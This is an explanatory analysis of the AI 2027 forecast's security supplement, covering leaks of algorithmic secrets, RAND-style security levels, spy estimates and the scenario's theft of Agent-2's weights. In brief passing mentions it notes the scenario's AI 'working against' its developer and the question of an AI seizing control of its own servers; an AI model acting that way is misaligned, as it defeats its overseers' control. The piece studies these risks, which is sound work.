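# The AI 2027 security forecast: leaks of algorithmic secrets and the theft of model weights

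## What the forecast predicts and how it measures security

*AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and 2030. Its five authors published it on 3 April 2025 through their research group, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI systems learn to write code as well as the best engineers, then take over AI research, and by the end of 2027 outperform humans at every cognitive task. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Romeo Dean, then finishing a computer science degree at Harvard, worked on the project part-time and wrote two of its five supplements, one on computing power and one on security.

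In *Security Forecast* (2025), Dean estimates how well the leading American and Chinese AI companies will protect their technology up to December 2027. The forecast calls them OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid naming real firms, and OpenBrain's successive models are Agent-1 to Agent-5. In the forecast, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's research methods more or less continuously, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2 itself. OpenBrain builds defences that could stop the best-resourced state attackers only after this theft, with heavy government help. Dean also estimates how well AI systems will hack, how far each country will sabotage the other's project, and whether an AI could seize control of its own servers.

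The February 2027 date for the theft of Agent-2 is probably best read as a detail the story needed. The team expected a theft at roughly that stage of AI progress, not necessarily in that month. Lifland discussed how literally to take such dates in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole less likely. They didn't simply pick the most likely event at every step, because that would exclude any drastic event that is unlikely in a given month, even if it is likely to happen eventually. For example, an event with a 3% chance of happening each month has about a two in three chance of happening at least once in three years.

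The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of AI that can do all human cognitive work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave that event a 50% chance, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The medians are later than the mode because such an AI might arrive soon but might also take decades.

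The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI is working against it, and in the "slowdown" ending it pauses to rebuild the system. Dean's figures follow the race ending, but the choice of ending has a limited effect on them because the story splits only in the autumn of 2027 and most of the figures describe earlier dates. The assumed speed of AI progress matters far more. In Dean's account companies tighten security largely because their models have become more valuable, so slower progress would delay both the threat and the defences. The web version of the scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, calls its forecast substantially better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

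### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Dean grades security against the theft of model weights and the theft of algorithmic secrets separately. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models.

Suppose a company has just trained a new model, and along the way one of its researchers found that presenting the training data in a different order halves the cost of training. To steal the model, a thief has to break into guarded servers and copy out a file of several terabytes without anyone noticing the network traffic. The discovery about data order fits in a paragraph. Anyone on the team, or any of the engineers who implemented it, could explain it to a competitor in conversation, and the company might never find out.

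Dean estimates that a thief would need to move about 1 kilobyte a month, or roughly 170 words of plain text, to keep up with the secrets, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. He describes the difference as around a million times, but it is about two billion times, which strengthens his point.

RAND, an American research organisation, had already chosen to focus on weights partly for this reason. RAND (2024) observed that a model's architecture, the design of the network before training, can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it. Few employees need to copy the weights freely, even if they use the model all day, so a company can route their work through software that makes copying difficult. No similar control exists for an idea that researchers have to understand to do their jobs.

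A thief can use stolen weights immediately. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips and staff to train a model, though it can then improve every model that person builds. In the scenario, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American AI companies but gain little, because Russia has no notable project in which to use them.

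Model weights become more valuable to steal as models start to do AI research, because a thief can use them to speed up its own work. The AI 2027 security forecast tracks this with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier leaves out gains from buying more computing power. In the scenario's early 2026, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5, and China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole the weights. Agent-2 later raises the multiplier to 3.

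Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It transfers some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights or theft from inside the company. RAND listed it among 38 routes of attack on weights. Dean's two scales leave it out, so a company could score well on both while a rival copies some of its model's abilities by querying the public version millions of times.

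### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

Dean took his scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the corresponding grade of attacker.

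| Attacker | Typical examples | People | Time | Budget up to | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
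| OC4 | Standard operations by state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from varied professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Budgets understate what a state can do, because an intelligence agency can reuse tools and infrastructure it already owns. RAND warned that one more operation costs far less than building those capabilities in full. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

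For each level, RAND listed the minimum measures a company would need. At SL2, the weights are kept only on servers, not on employees' own devices. SL3 adds copy-resistant software for everyone who works with the weights and a programme to detect disloyal staff. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave storage. RAND offered these lists as benchmarks and said that deciding which real systems meet them is "challenging and even controversial".

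RAND acknowledged that combining money, skill, staff and access into one scale has a drawback. A disgruntled employee, for example, may have no budget or hacking skill, yet shares a grade with criminal syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. That seems workable for weights, but insiders are the most obvious way for secrets to leak, so it matters a great deal where the scale places insiders. Dean addresses this by giving attackers from OC3 upwards a growing ability to recruit or coerce staff, although he doesn't quantify it in his definitions.

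### The forecast's two definitions

RAND defined SL1 to SL4 by what a system "can likely thwart". Dean keeps RAND's five attackers and adds a probability and a deadline, which RAND's definitions lack.

A company has a given weights security level, or WSL, if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching grade from stealing its frontier model weights in under two months. At WSL3, for example, it would have that chance of stopping ten professional criminals with a million dollars.

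Dean expects a frontier model of April 2027 to take up 10 terabytes, so a thief would have to move 5 terabytes a month to meet the two-month deadline. The rates he lists for December 2025 and December 2026 are slower, and would take three to four months. Since an OC4 operation lasts a year and an OC5 operation longer, the two months presumably cover only getting the file out, not planting spies and finding weaknesses.

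A defence that stops 95% of attacks can still fail fairly often if the attacker keeps trying. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give the attacker about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn from failures, but a company at WSL4 would still have reason to worry about a state that tried again every few months.

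The secrets security level (SSL) uses the same attackers and the same 95% threshold but measures loss differently. A company meets a given level if, with 95% probability, an attacker of the matching grade gets no more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the last month. Dean measures the information as plain text, which may be code or ordinary language, and ranks it by usefulness. The forecast therefore uses 10 kilobytes, or three to four pages, to represent a month of progress at a leading AI company.

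The definition makes a vague idea concrete, but nobody could use it to audit a company. An auditor would have to rank everything the company learned that month, and researchers often cannot tell which of their results will turn out to be important. The definition also covers only recent information, so a company whose older methods had all leaked could still have a high SSL. That makes sense if the concern is the size of the company's lead, but less so if the concern is what a rival can build.

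Dean grades a company's protection of its weights and its secrets on separate scales, and for most of the forecast OpenBrain protects its weights better than its secrets. He cautions that secrets being harder to protect does not by itself prove that their grade will be much lower, since a company might put extra effort into protecting them. He also publishes fractional grades, such as WSL 3.8, and rounds them down to get the whole grades listed next to them. Because the levels are defined as pass or fail, the fraction can only be his impression of how close a company is to the next level.

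### Where the estimates come from

Most of the grades are the authors' judgement, based on what they knew of the companies and the incentives they expected each side to face. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote of the scenario as a whole that "much of this is guesswork", and Dean invites readers to dispute his numbers. The only data gathered for the security supplement come from two unpublished polls of security professionals at events run through FAR.Labs, a shared Berkeley workspace for AI safety and security.

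The first poll took place at a workshop on 16 November 2024. Dean reports 30 participants and a response rate of 90%, which matches the 27 answers he tabulates. Respondents marked "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" for three statements about state theft of weights and how hard SL5 would be to reach. The second poll, held over Zoom on 23 January 2025, had 10 participants and the same response rate. Respondents gave numerical estimates of the probability of certain events, or of the level of hacking skill at which an AI could do certain things. One question was about foreign spies in a national AI project.

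Even a random sample of 27 answers would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way on an evenly split question. In a group of ten, one person changing an answer from 0% to 100% moves the average by ten points, and Dean gives only a single figure for each January question, without showing how widely the answers varied. Decimals such as 41.5% imply more precision than the polls can have.

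Selection is probably the bigger problem. On the day of the first poll, FAR.Labs hosted the AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop*, whose organisers wanted to introduce experienced cybersecurity practitioners to the main arguments about catastrophic risk from AI. The poll appears to have been taken at this event. If so, the respondents knew their field, but they had also chosen to spend a Saturday on the subject and may have heard the arguments for concern before they answered. The high response rate doesn't correct for this, because it only shows that most people in the room took part. The polls are decent evidence that practitioners who take AI risk seriously did not find the forecast's general direction far-fetched. They don't show much about what security professionals in general believed, and they cannot support a particular month or a difference of a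 few points.

Dean also departed from some of the answers. The January group gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate, a planned American computing cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 standards before 2028. In the forecast, OpenBrain reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027. The group gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a theft of weights within a month, and in the story it does. Dean's reason for both choices is that AI advances quickly in the scenario and the government gets involved early. The group gave only a 32.8% chance that the government, on learning of a theft, would step in urgently and bring security up to SL5 within six months. Dean did not adjust this answer upward, and allowed twelve months.

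Some adjustment of this kind is reasonable. The participants were forecasting the real world, whereas Dean was describing one in which AI advances unusually fast, and in a scenario, an event with a 47% chance must either happen or not. But the polls provide no basis for choosing the size of the adjustment. The late-2027 date for WSL5 is Dean's own estimate, and anyone who expects slower AI progress than in the scenario has little reason to raise the group's 41.5%.

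## How the forecast expects secrets to leak, 2024 to 2027

Dean expects OpenBrain's research methods to leak to China during 2025, 2026 and most of 2027, mainly through the company's own staff. He estimates how many "privileged access employees" each company has, meaning people authorised to see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. He also estimates how many of them are "compromised", meaning they pass information to the other side, as spies or under coercion. The table lists these estimates alongside the secrets security level (SSL), which grades a company by the strongest attacker it could stop from obtaining its recent methods.

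| Date | OpenBrain SSL | DeepCent SSL | OpenBrain privileged staff | DeepCent privileged staff | OpenBrain compromised staff | DeepCent compromised staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 400 | 20 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 2 | 300 | 300 | 3 | 1 |
| August 2027 | 3 | 4 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
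| December 2027 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

China can mount the strongest attacks, so it can get past any security level below SSL5. OpenBrain could therefore improve from SSL1 to SSL3 and still lose its methods to Chinese intelligence every month.

### From open offices to wiretaps

Dean estimated that at the end of 2024, around 1,000 people at the leading American company had fairly broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory. A competitor could learn these methods by hiring those people. Dean thought that even a fairly amateur attempt might succeed, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner or a phishing message aimed at one employee. Twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 also thought that amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, former employees and easily tricked staff, because these routes depend more on the company's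 mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

DeepCent's grade is 0 because the leading Chinese companies were publishing their models and methods and so had little to hide. Dean expects them to see no reason to stop while they are well behind, because their discoveries would not help the Americans much and they gain from sharing with one another.

The AI 2027 security forecast expects security in American offices to change little through 2026. SSL2 would stop a lone professional hacker, but not a million-dollar operation. An attacker could also steal secrets without an insider, for example by breaking into the company's Slack messages. The forecast expects the number of people with privileged access to double, and the share of them who are compromised to rise from 0.5% to 1% as governments take more interest in AI. Together these changes raise the number of leakers from 5 to 20.

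The lockdown begins in January 2027, when OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2's full capabilities to 200 of its own people and 50 government officials. This group includes several spies, who according to AI Futures Project are often coerced, for example because they have family in China. After China steals Agent-2 in February, the government presses for tighter control of people as well as servers. By April only 300 employees have privileged access, and three of them are compromised. The share is still 1%, so by these figures OpenBrain shuts out most of its spies by cutting off access for most of its staff, without getting any better at telling who is disloyal.

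In May, staff still work from an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. A Defense Department contract then requires everyone working on the models to get a security clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect political views. It does the same to some AI safety sympathisers because they might become whistleblowers. One spy still gets through. The spy is not a Chinese national, so screening by nationality would miss them. They may have been blackmailed, sympathise with the Chinese Communist Party, or believe the secrets are going to some other country.

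*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two options for vetting AI researchers in sensitive roles. One is to extend the national security clearance process to them. The other is to use selected parts of that process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance.

In August the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last spy. In Dean's supplement, the spy instead loses access when OpenBrain cuts the number of privileged employees from 200 to 100. That remedy is less reliable, because the spy would have an even chance of keeping access if OpenBrain chose the remaining 100 at random.

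OpenBrain can make these cuts only because AI has taken over most of the research. By June 2027 in the story, most of its human staff can no longer contribute usefully. A company that still needed 2,000 researchers could not shut out 1,900 of them without greatly slowing its progress, so if automation came more slowly, many more people would probably have access for longer.

In the forecast, DeepCent tightens its security earlier than OpenBrain because Chinese leaders fear American sabotage. By early 2027, they are moving researchers to a guarded site with no outside network connections. Dean expects the last American spy to lose access in May 2027 and DeepCent to reach SSL4 by August, before OpenBrain does. DeepCent then falls behind again because its AI systems are worse than OpenBrain's at surveillance and security work.

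### How many spies to expect

Dean starts from a compromise rate of about 0.5%, which he calls roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. That would mean about five spies, but he gives no names, count or source.

Five is a defensible count of the spies, depending on who qualifies. Historians have identified at least four Soviet sources at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. Another Soviet agent, George Koval, worked at the project's sites in Oak Ridge and Dayton. Greenglass would not be on most lists of the thousand most important people, and counting only Fuchs and Hall would lower the rate to 0.2%. But Seborer's role became public only in 2019, so other spies may remain undiscovered. Even if five were exactly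 right, the count is so small that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

The comparison with AI companies is also loose. The known atomic spies mostly acted from political conviction, for a wartime ally, whereas the scenario's spies are often people under pressure. The Manhattan Project vetted its scientists and censored their letters, which no AI company did in 2024. These differences could push the rate in either direction. The 0.5% figure seems reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 10 compromised employees from 20.

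Dean's other evidence is his January 2025 poll of ten security professionals. They estimated the chance that a group of 200 top AI researchers in a government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected the group to avoid this. The average answer was 51.0% for an American project and 31.7% for a Chinese one. Dean uses the American figure to justify assuming one spy remains among OpenBrain's last 200 people, and the lower Chinese figure to justify fewer spies at DeepCent. His table is inconsistent with this for December 2025, when it gives DeepCent 10 compromised employees out of 1,000, a higher rate than OpenBrain's 10 out of 1,500.

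Dean does not work out what the poll implies for groups of other sizes, but this can be estimated by assuming that each researcher has the same probability *p* of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are loyal is then (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 49% gives a *p* of about 0.36%, or one person in 280.

| Size of group | Chance of at least one compromised person |
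|---|---|
| 200 | 51% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 14 | 5% |

Halving the group from 200 to 100 still leaves a 30% chance of a spy, so Dean's figure of zero for December 2027 is the most likely outcome on these assumptions but far from certain. To bring the risk down to 5%, OpenBrain would have to share its important methods with only about 14 people, or keep the group at 100 and reduce the rate of spies to one in 2,000. The lower rate would require vetting about seven times as effective as the poll respondents had in mind.

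The assumption of independence is probably too generous. One recruit can point a foreign service towards colleagues who are in debt or have relatives abroad, and a flaw in vetting would let through several spies. If spies tend to come in clusters, halving the group reduces the risk by less than the table suggests. However, a company would try to keep the people it trusts most. The answers also concern a government project, and a private company that rushed to introduce clearances might do worse.

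### Why having no spies is not the same as SSL5

Dean writes that a single spy among 200 employees would make SSL5 almost impossible. Under his definitions, a privileged employee can see more than 2 of the top 20 kilobytes, and a company fails the test if more than 1 kilobyte of the top 10 leaks, so one well-placed person could usually cause the failure alone.

Removing every spy would still not be enough for SSL5, which requires a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority state operation. A company with no spies today might have been lucky, or might acquire one next month. The count also leaves out anyone without privileged access, such as a cleaner or a network administrator. Loyal employees can also leak secrets. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat, and the risks they stressed included employees giving secrets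 away in casual conversation or conference talks. The same report lists reading a screen over someone's shoulder, listening devices, compromised suppliers and internal AI tools. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal a method to an employee who has no permission to see it. This risk would presumably grow as OpenBrain replaces researchers with AI systems.

A company can also limit the damage from a spy without finding them. RAND recommends compartments, which restrict each person to one area of the research so that nobody can steal all of it. At the highest level, no one may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. By Dean's measure, the company would have to divide its work so finely that hardly anyone had privileged access. That is difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

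Dean's text and his table differ on two points. The text has China staying at SSL2 until it steals Agent-2, while the table has it at 0 or 1. The more important difference is when OpenBrain reaches SSL5. In the table, this happens in December 2027. In the text, the number of privileged employees falls to around 100 by the end of 2027, and relocating researchers and cutting network connections then takes another three to six months, so OpenBrain reaches SSL5 between about March and June 2028. In a scenario where AI goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them within a few months, another three to six months of leaks could include the most valuable discoveries.

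The later date fits Dean's reasoning better, but even that looks optimistic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top level to require shielded and isolated buildings, on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and separate supply chains. They warn that construction and accreditation can take years. Dean relies on superhuman AI to do most of the surveillance and security planning, which might shorten the work considerably, but constructing buildings and relocating staff would still take time. OpenBrain would need to have started well before 2027, but in the story it still has the offices of an ordinary technology company in May 2027.

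### What leaked secrets are worth

The forecast doesn't model how long a leaked method takes to improve a rival's AI. The rival has to understand the method, check that it works on its own systems and use it in training. A technique for refining a finished model might be usable within weeks, while a new design would have to wait for the next large training run. In the scenario, OpenBrain itself would need 150 days to train a model on the scale its new data centres allow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Dean's forecast as an example of a quantitative approach, but chose not to estimate the impact of stealing particular methods.

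In the story, the leaks seem to have a modest effect. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind despite what AI Futures Project calls "constant low-level poaching of algorithmic secrets". By August 2027 DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2, and the last spy has passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but DeepCent is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace.

The leaks may still have helped DeepCent, which might have been a year behind without them instead of six months. The forecast bases the six months on the release of R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, one month after OpenAI's comparable o1, and not on an estimate of espionage. It widens that one-month gap because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. If leaks were already helping Chinese companies at that time, the six-month estimate includes their effect.

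Sceptics of the threat can point out that hands-on skill is one limit on what a thief could do with stolen ideas. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) used the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Training a large model also takes a lot of practical knowledge about what goes wrong and how to fix it, and little of that would fit into Dean's 10 kilobytes a month.

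Lohn also answered the skill objection by noting that companies are reorganising their internal knowledge so that AI agents can use it, which puts more of what used to exist only in people's heads into files that a hacker can copy. As OpenBrain hands research to AI systems in 2027, fewer humans know the secrets, but the systems' records of experiments, failures and repairs could give a thief much of the missing experience. The objection is also weaker for China than for most countries. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and companies that close behind already know how to train large models.

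The other limit is computing power, and AI 2027 largely agrees with the sceptics about it. The scenario attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its shortage of chips. In August 2027 DeepCent has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and stealing documents doesn't directly change that.

Better methods can partly make up for fewer chips, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen insights can help a rival "leapfrog resource constraints", and estimate that algorithmic progress has been cutting the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. At that rate, six months of progress has the same effect as about 1.7 times as much computing power, which would offset most of OpenBrain's twofold advantage. The gain from leaks would be smaller, because DeepCent would have found some of the methods itself. But leaks become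 more valuable as research speeds up. By June 2027 OpenBrain is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month, so a single month's secrets could cut the computing power DeepCent needs nearly threefold.

A shortage of chips also makes other people's results more useful. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander discusses the objection that AI research cannot speed up very much because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. He accepts that the objection is partly right, but replies that greater intelligence can still speed up research in small ways with the same number of chips, for example if the same researchers work faster, and that these gains compound. The AI researchers surveyed by the scenario's team mostly expected AI to make their work somewhat faster even without extra computing power. Alexander was writing about the pace of research, not about theft,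 but if experiments are the bottleneck, a spy who reports which ideas worked saves the rival from testing the ones that failed. OpenBrain spends a quarter of its computing power on experiments in June 2027. DeepCent, with half as many chips, would gain a lot from skipping even some of those experiments.

Since DeepCent also has competent researchers, steady leaks could plausibly keep it a few months behind rather than further back. The leaks would be unlikely to put it ahead, because a company that copies another's methods has to wait for the other to discover them.

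## The theft of Agent-2 and the dispute over it

With the help of leaked research methods, DeepCent stays about six months behind OpenBrain until early 2027. In February, China narrows that gap by stealing Agent-2 itself. At the time of the theft, OpenBrain is at weights security level 3 (WSL3), which should stop a major criminal group but not a determined state.

### How well each company protects its weights

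Dean grades both companies on six dates. He also estimates how large a leading model's file would be and how fast a thief would have to copy it.

| Date | OpenBrain WSL | DeepCent WSL | File size (TB) | Copying rate needed (TB a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
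| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

At the end of 2024, Dean put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2. They were start-ups that had only begun to take security seriously, and he assumed that around 1,000 employees worked with the weights in their daily research. He thought the companies could not reliably stop a disloyal employee among so many. Google, an older and larger company, might already have been at WSL3. He expected little change during 2025 because the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving away models close to the best American ones. That made secrecy less valuable, while easy access to the weights still helped researchers work faster.

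Both companies reach WSL3 by the end of 2026, mainly by restricting the high-bandwidth connections out of their data centres. OpenBrain tightens its security because its models have begun to speed up AI research, so a six-month lead can compound. China has begun merging its AI companies into one national project and worries that the United States will sabotage the project.

DeepCent reaches WSL4 first, by April 2027. OpenBrain reaches it only after the theft. DeepCent has had state help for longer, and China is concentrating its computing power on one site while OpenBrain's data centres are scattered. Dean allows 12 months for reaching WSL5, but the table gives OpenBrain only ten if the government's effort begins in February 2027.

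Dean's November 2024 poll of security professionals supports the forecast's general direction. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach SL5, RAND's highest level, without legal pressure and government help, and five disagreed. Fifteen disagreed that the government could bring a whole AI project up to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority with a budget of more than $100 billion, and six agreed.

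A margin of 21 to 2 is wide even for a self-selected group. But the statement covered theft by any state within five years, so someone could agree with it and still think a Chinese theft in February 2027 unlikely.

### The theft

In the story, Chinese leaders first consider stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026. Their hackers believe they can do it with the help of spies inside OpenBrain, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its defences. The leaders can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model that they may be unable to steal. They wait and later steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, compared with a doubling from the latest version of Agent-1.

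OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government in February 2027, and officials are most interested in its hacking ability. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract. According to AI Futures Project, these "come too late". China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2, and someone with administrator access to OpenBrain's servers helps the thieves, whether willingly, under coercion or without realising it. The theft takes less than two hours from the first break-in to the end of the file transfer. Russia tries to steal the model at about the same time and fails, because it started late and had not infiltrated the right places.

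A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. This quick discovery prompts the government to help tighten security at OpenBrain. If nobody had noticed the theft, OpenBrain might have left the same weaknesses in place for Agent-3. Dean's second poll put the chance of Washington finding out within a month at slightly below even.

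OpenBrain might not have learned of the theft later, either. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* describes how a developer could recognise a stolen model by training it in advance to react to a secret phrase, then trying the phrase on any suspicious model that a foreign company released or sold access to. But DeepCent uses Agent-2 for its own research, so OpenBrain would have nothing to test.

The current AI 2027 website and a PDF archived in July 2025 describe different ways that the thieves get around the encryption protecting the weights. The website's account ends with a note numbered 99, although the notes around it are numbered about 50, which suggests that someone added it later. The most likely reason for the change is a technical correction. In the PDF, an administrator's permissions are enough to defeat the encryption, but the technology is meant to protect data even from server administrators.

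The file size also changed, from about 2.5 terabytes in the PDF to about 3 on the website. The PDF describes the file as five trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the model, at half precision. That takes two bytes per parameter, so the file should have been 10 terabytes. The website removes the error by leaving out the parameter count, but 3 terabytes is still much smaller than the 8 to 10 that Dean expects of a leading model around that time. Compression could explain part of the difference, since storing each parameter in half a byte, instead of the one byte he assumes, would reduce 8 terabytes to 4.

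The size of the file hardly matters for the theft. The data centre can send out about 100 gigabytes a second, so the thieves could still take a file three times as large the same morning. A more serious problem is that the data centre's connections should already have been restricted. Dean calls restricting them the main challenge of WSL3, which OpenBrain has reached by December 2026, and he lists 2.5 terabytes a month as the rate a thief would then need. The thieves in the story move 3 terabytes at more than 400 times that rate. WSL3 is not guaranteed to stop a state, and the thieves may have disabled the monitoring, but OpenBrain seems to have left open the connections it had supposedly restricted the year before.

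### The American response and China's gain

After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. In the footnotes to AI 2027, OpenBrain closes most external connections but keeps the ones between data centres that are training models together, and protects these with more monitoring and another layer of encryption. Closing every fast connection out of the data centres would be the simplest protection, but it would slow large file transfers too much.

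The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. Dean estimates that American sabotage slows DeepCent by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December, while Chinese sabotage slows OpenBrain by at most 5%. One of the scenario's authors later gave a different working assumption, that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, and said the team was quite unsure of it. If attack were easier than defence, sabotage could slow both projects a lot and the theft would matter less.

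In AI 2027, DeepCent first uses the stolen Agent-2 to run its own chips more efficiently. China has a mixture of chip types that are hard to connect and program. Agent-2 helps engineers work through these problems, and within about a month DeepCent is using its hardware almost as efficiently as the American companies. By August, DeepCent has also trained Agent-2 further.

DeepCent is then two months behind, with an AI R&D progress multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. Judging by Dean's figures, the theft seems to help only for a short time. DeepCent's multiplier is 75% of OpenBrain's in December 2026 and 80% in April 2027, but it falls to 40% in August and 20% in December. In the race ending of AI 2027, DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China is desperate for a treaty to slow both countries down.

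DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks from six months to two in calendar time but grows in terms of research progress, because OpenBrain is accelerating so quickly. At the multipliers of 1.5 to 2 that OpenBrain has during 2026, six months of its work is worth 9 to 12 months of algorithmic progress at the normal human pace. Between June and August 2027 its multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so two months of its work is worth 20 to 50. Stealing Agent-2 isn't enough for DeepCent to keep up. Without it, DeepCent would presumably have been much further behind, though Dean doesn't estimate by how much.

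### Would China stop at one theft?

In an online discussion in 2025, one reader called it naive to expect a state with spies inside the company to steal the weights only once or twice. A member of the scenario's team agreed that China could very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and said the choice had been a toss-up. The team settled on one theft for two main reasons. First, OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. Second, China would be only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so it would gain too little from stealing another model to justify the attempt.

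Banerjee also considers the possibility that attackers get only one chance, but says he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. Dean's grades are consistent with many chances. OpenBrain does not reach WSL5 until December 2027, so for most of the year it has less than a 95% chance of stopping China's best operation. The grades don't show how much less, so the chance could be 90% or 20%.

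The argument that China would gain little from a second theft is weak on its own. A two-month gap in mid-2027 contains years' worth of ordinary research, and some Chinese officials in the story do propose another attempt, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. The argument is much stronger if the theft takes two months, because DeepCent would have built a model about as good by the time China had the whole file. The case for a single theft therefore depends largely on how long OpenBrain can make the copying take.

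OpenBrain does this with upload limits, which cap the amount of data that can leave a data centre. At 5 terabytes a month, the rate in Dean's table for April 2027, a thief would need two months to copy a 10-terabyte model. That is about 2 megabytes a second, or one fifty-thousandth of what the data centre in the story could send in February. The longer a theft takes, the more time OpenBrain has to notice it. AI 2027 is more optimistic in its entry for May 2027, where the limits would stretch a theft of Agent-3 to more than three months. It concedes that this would not guarantee safety against a billion-dollar operation, and relies on American intelligence agencies to detect one in advance.

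Smaller models would make upload limits less effective. A reviewer of the draft scenario thought that China would probably have stolen the full weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4 too. He had become less confident in upload limits because companies were getting more ability out of smaller models and thieves might be able to compress a model further than he had thought. At 5 terabytes a month, a file the size of the stolen Agent-2 would take 18 days to copy instead of two months. China would then have a model about six weeks ahead of its own, which at OpenBrain's June 2027 pace equals more than a year of ordinary algorithmic progress.

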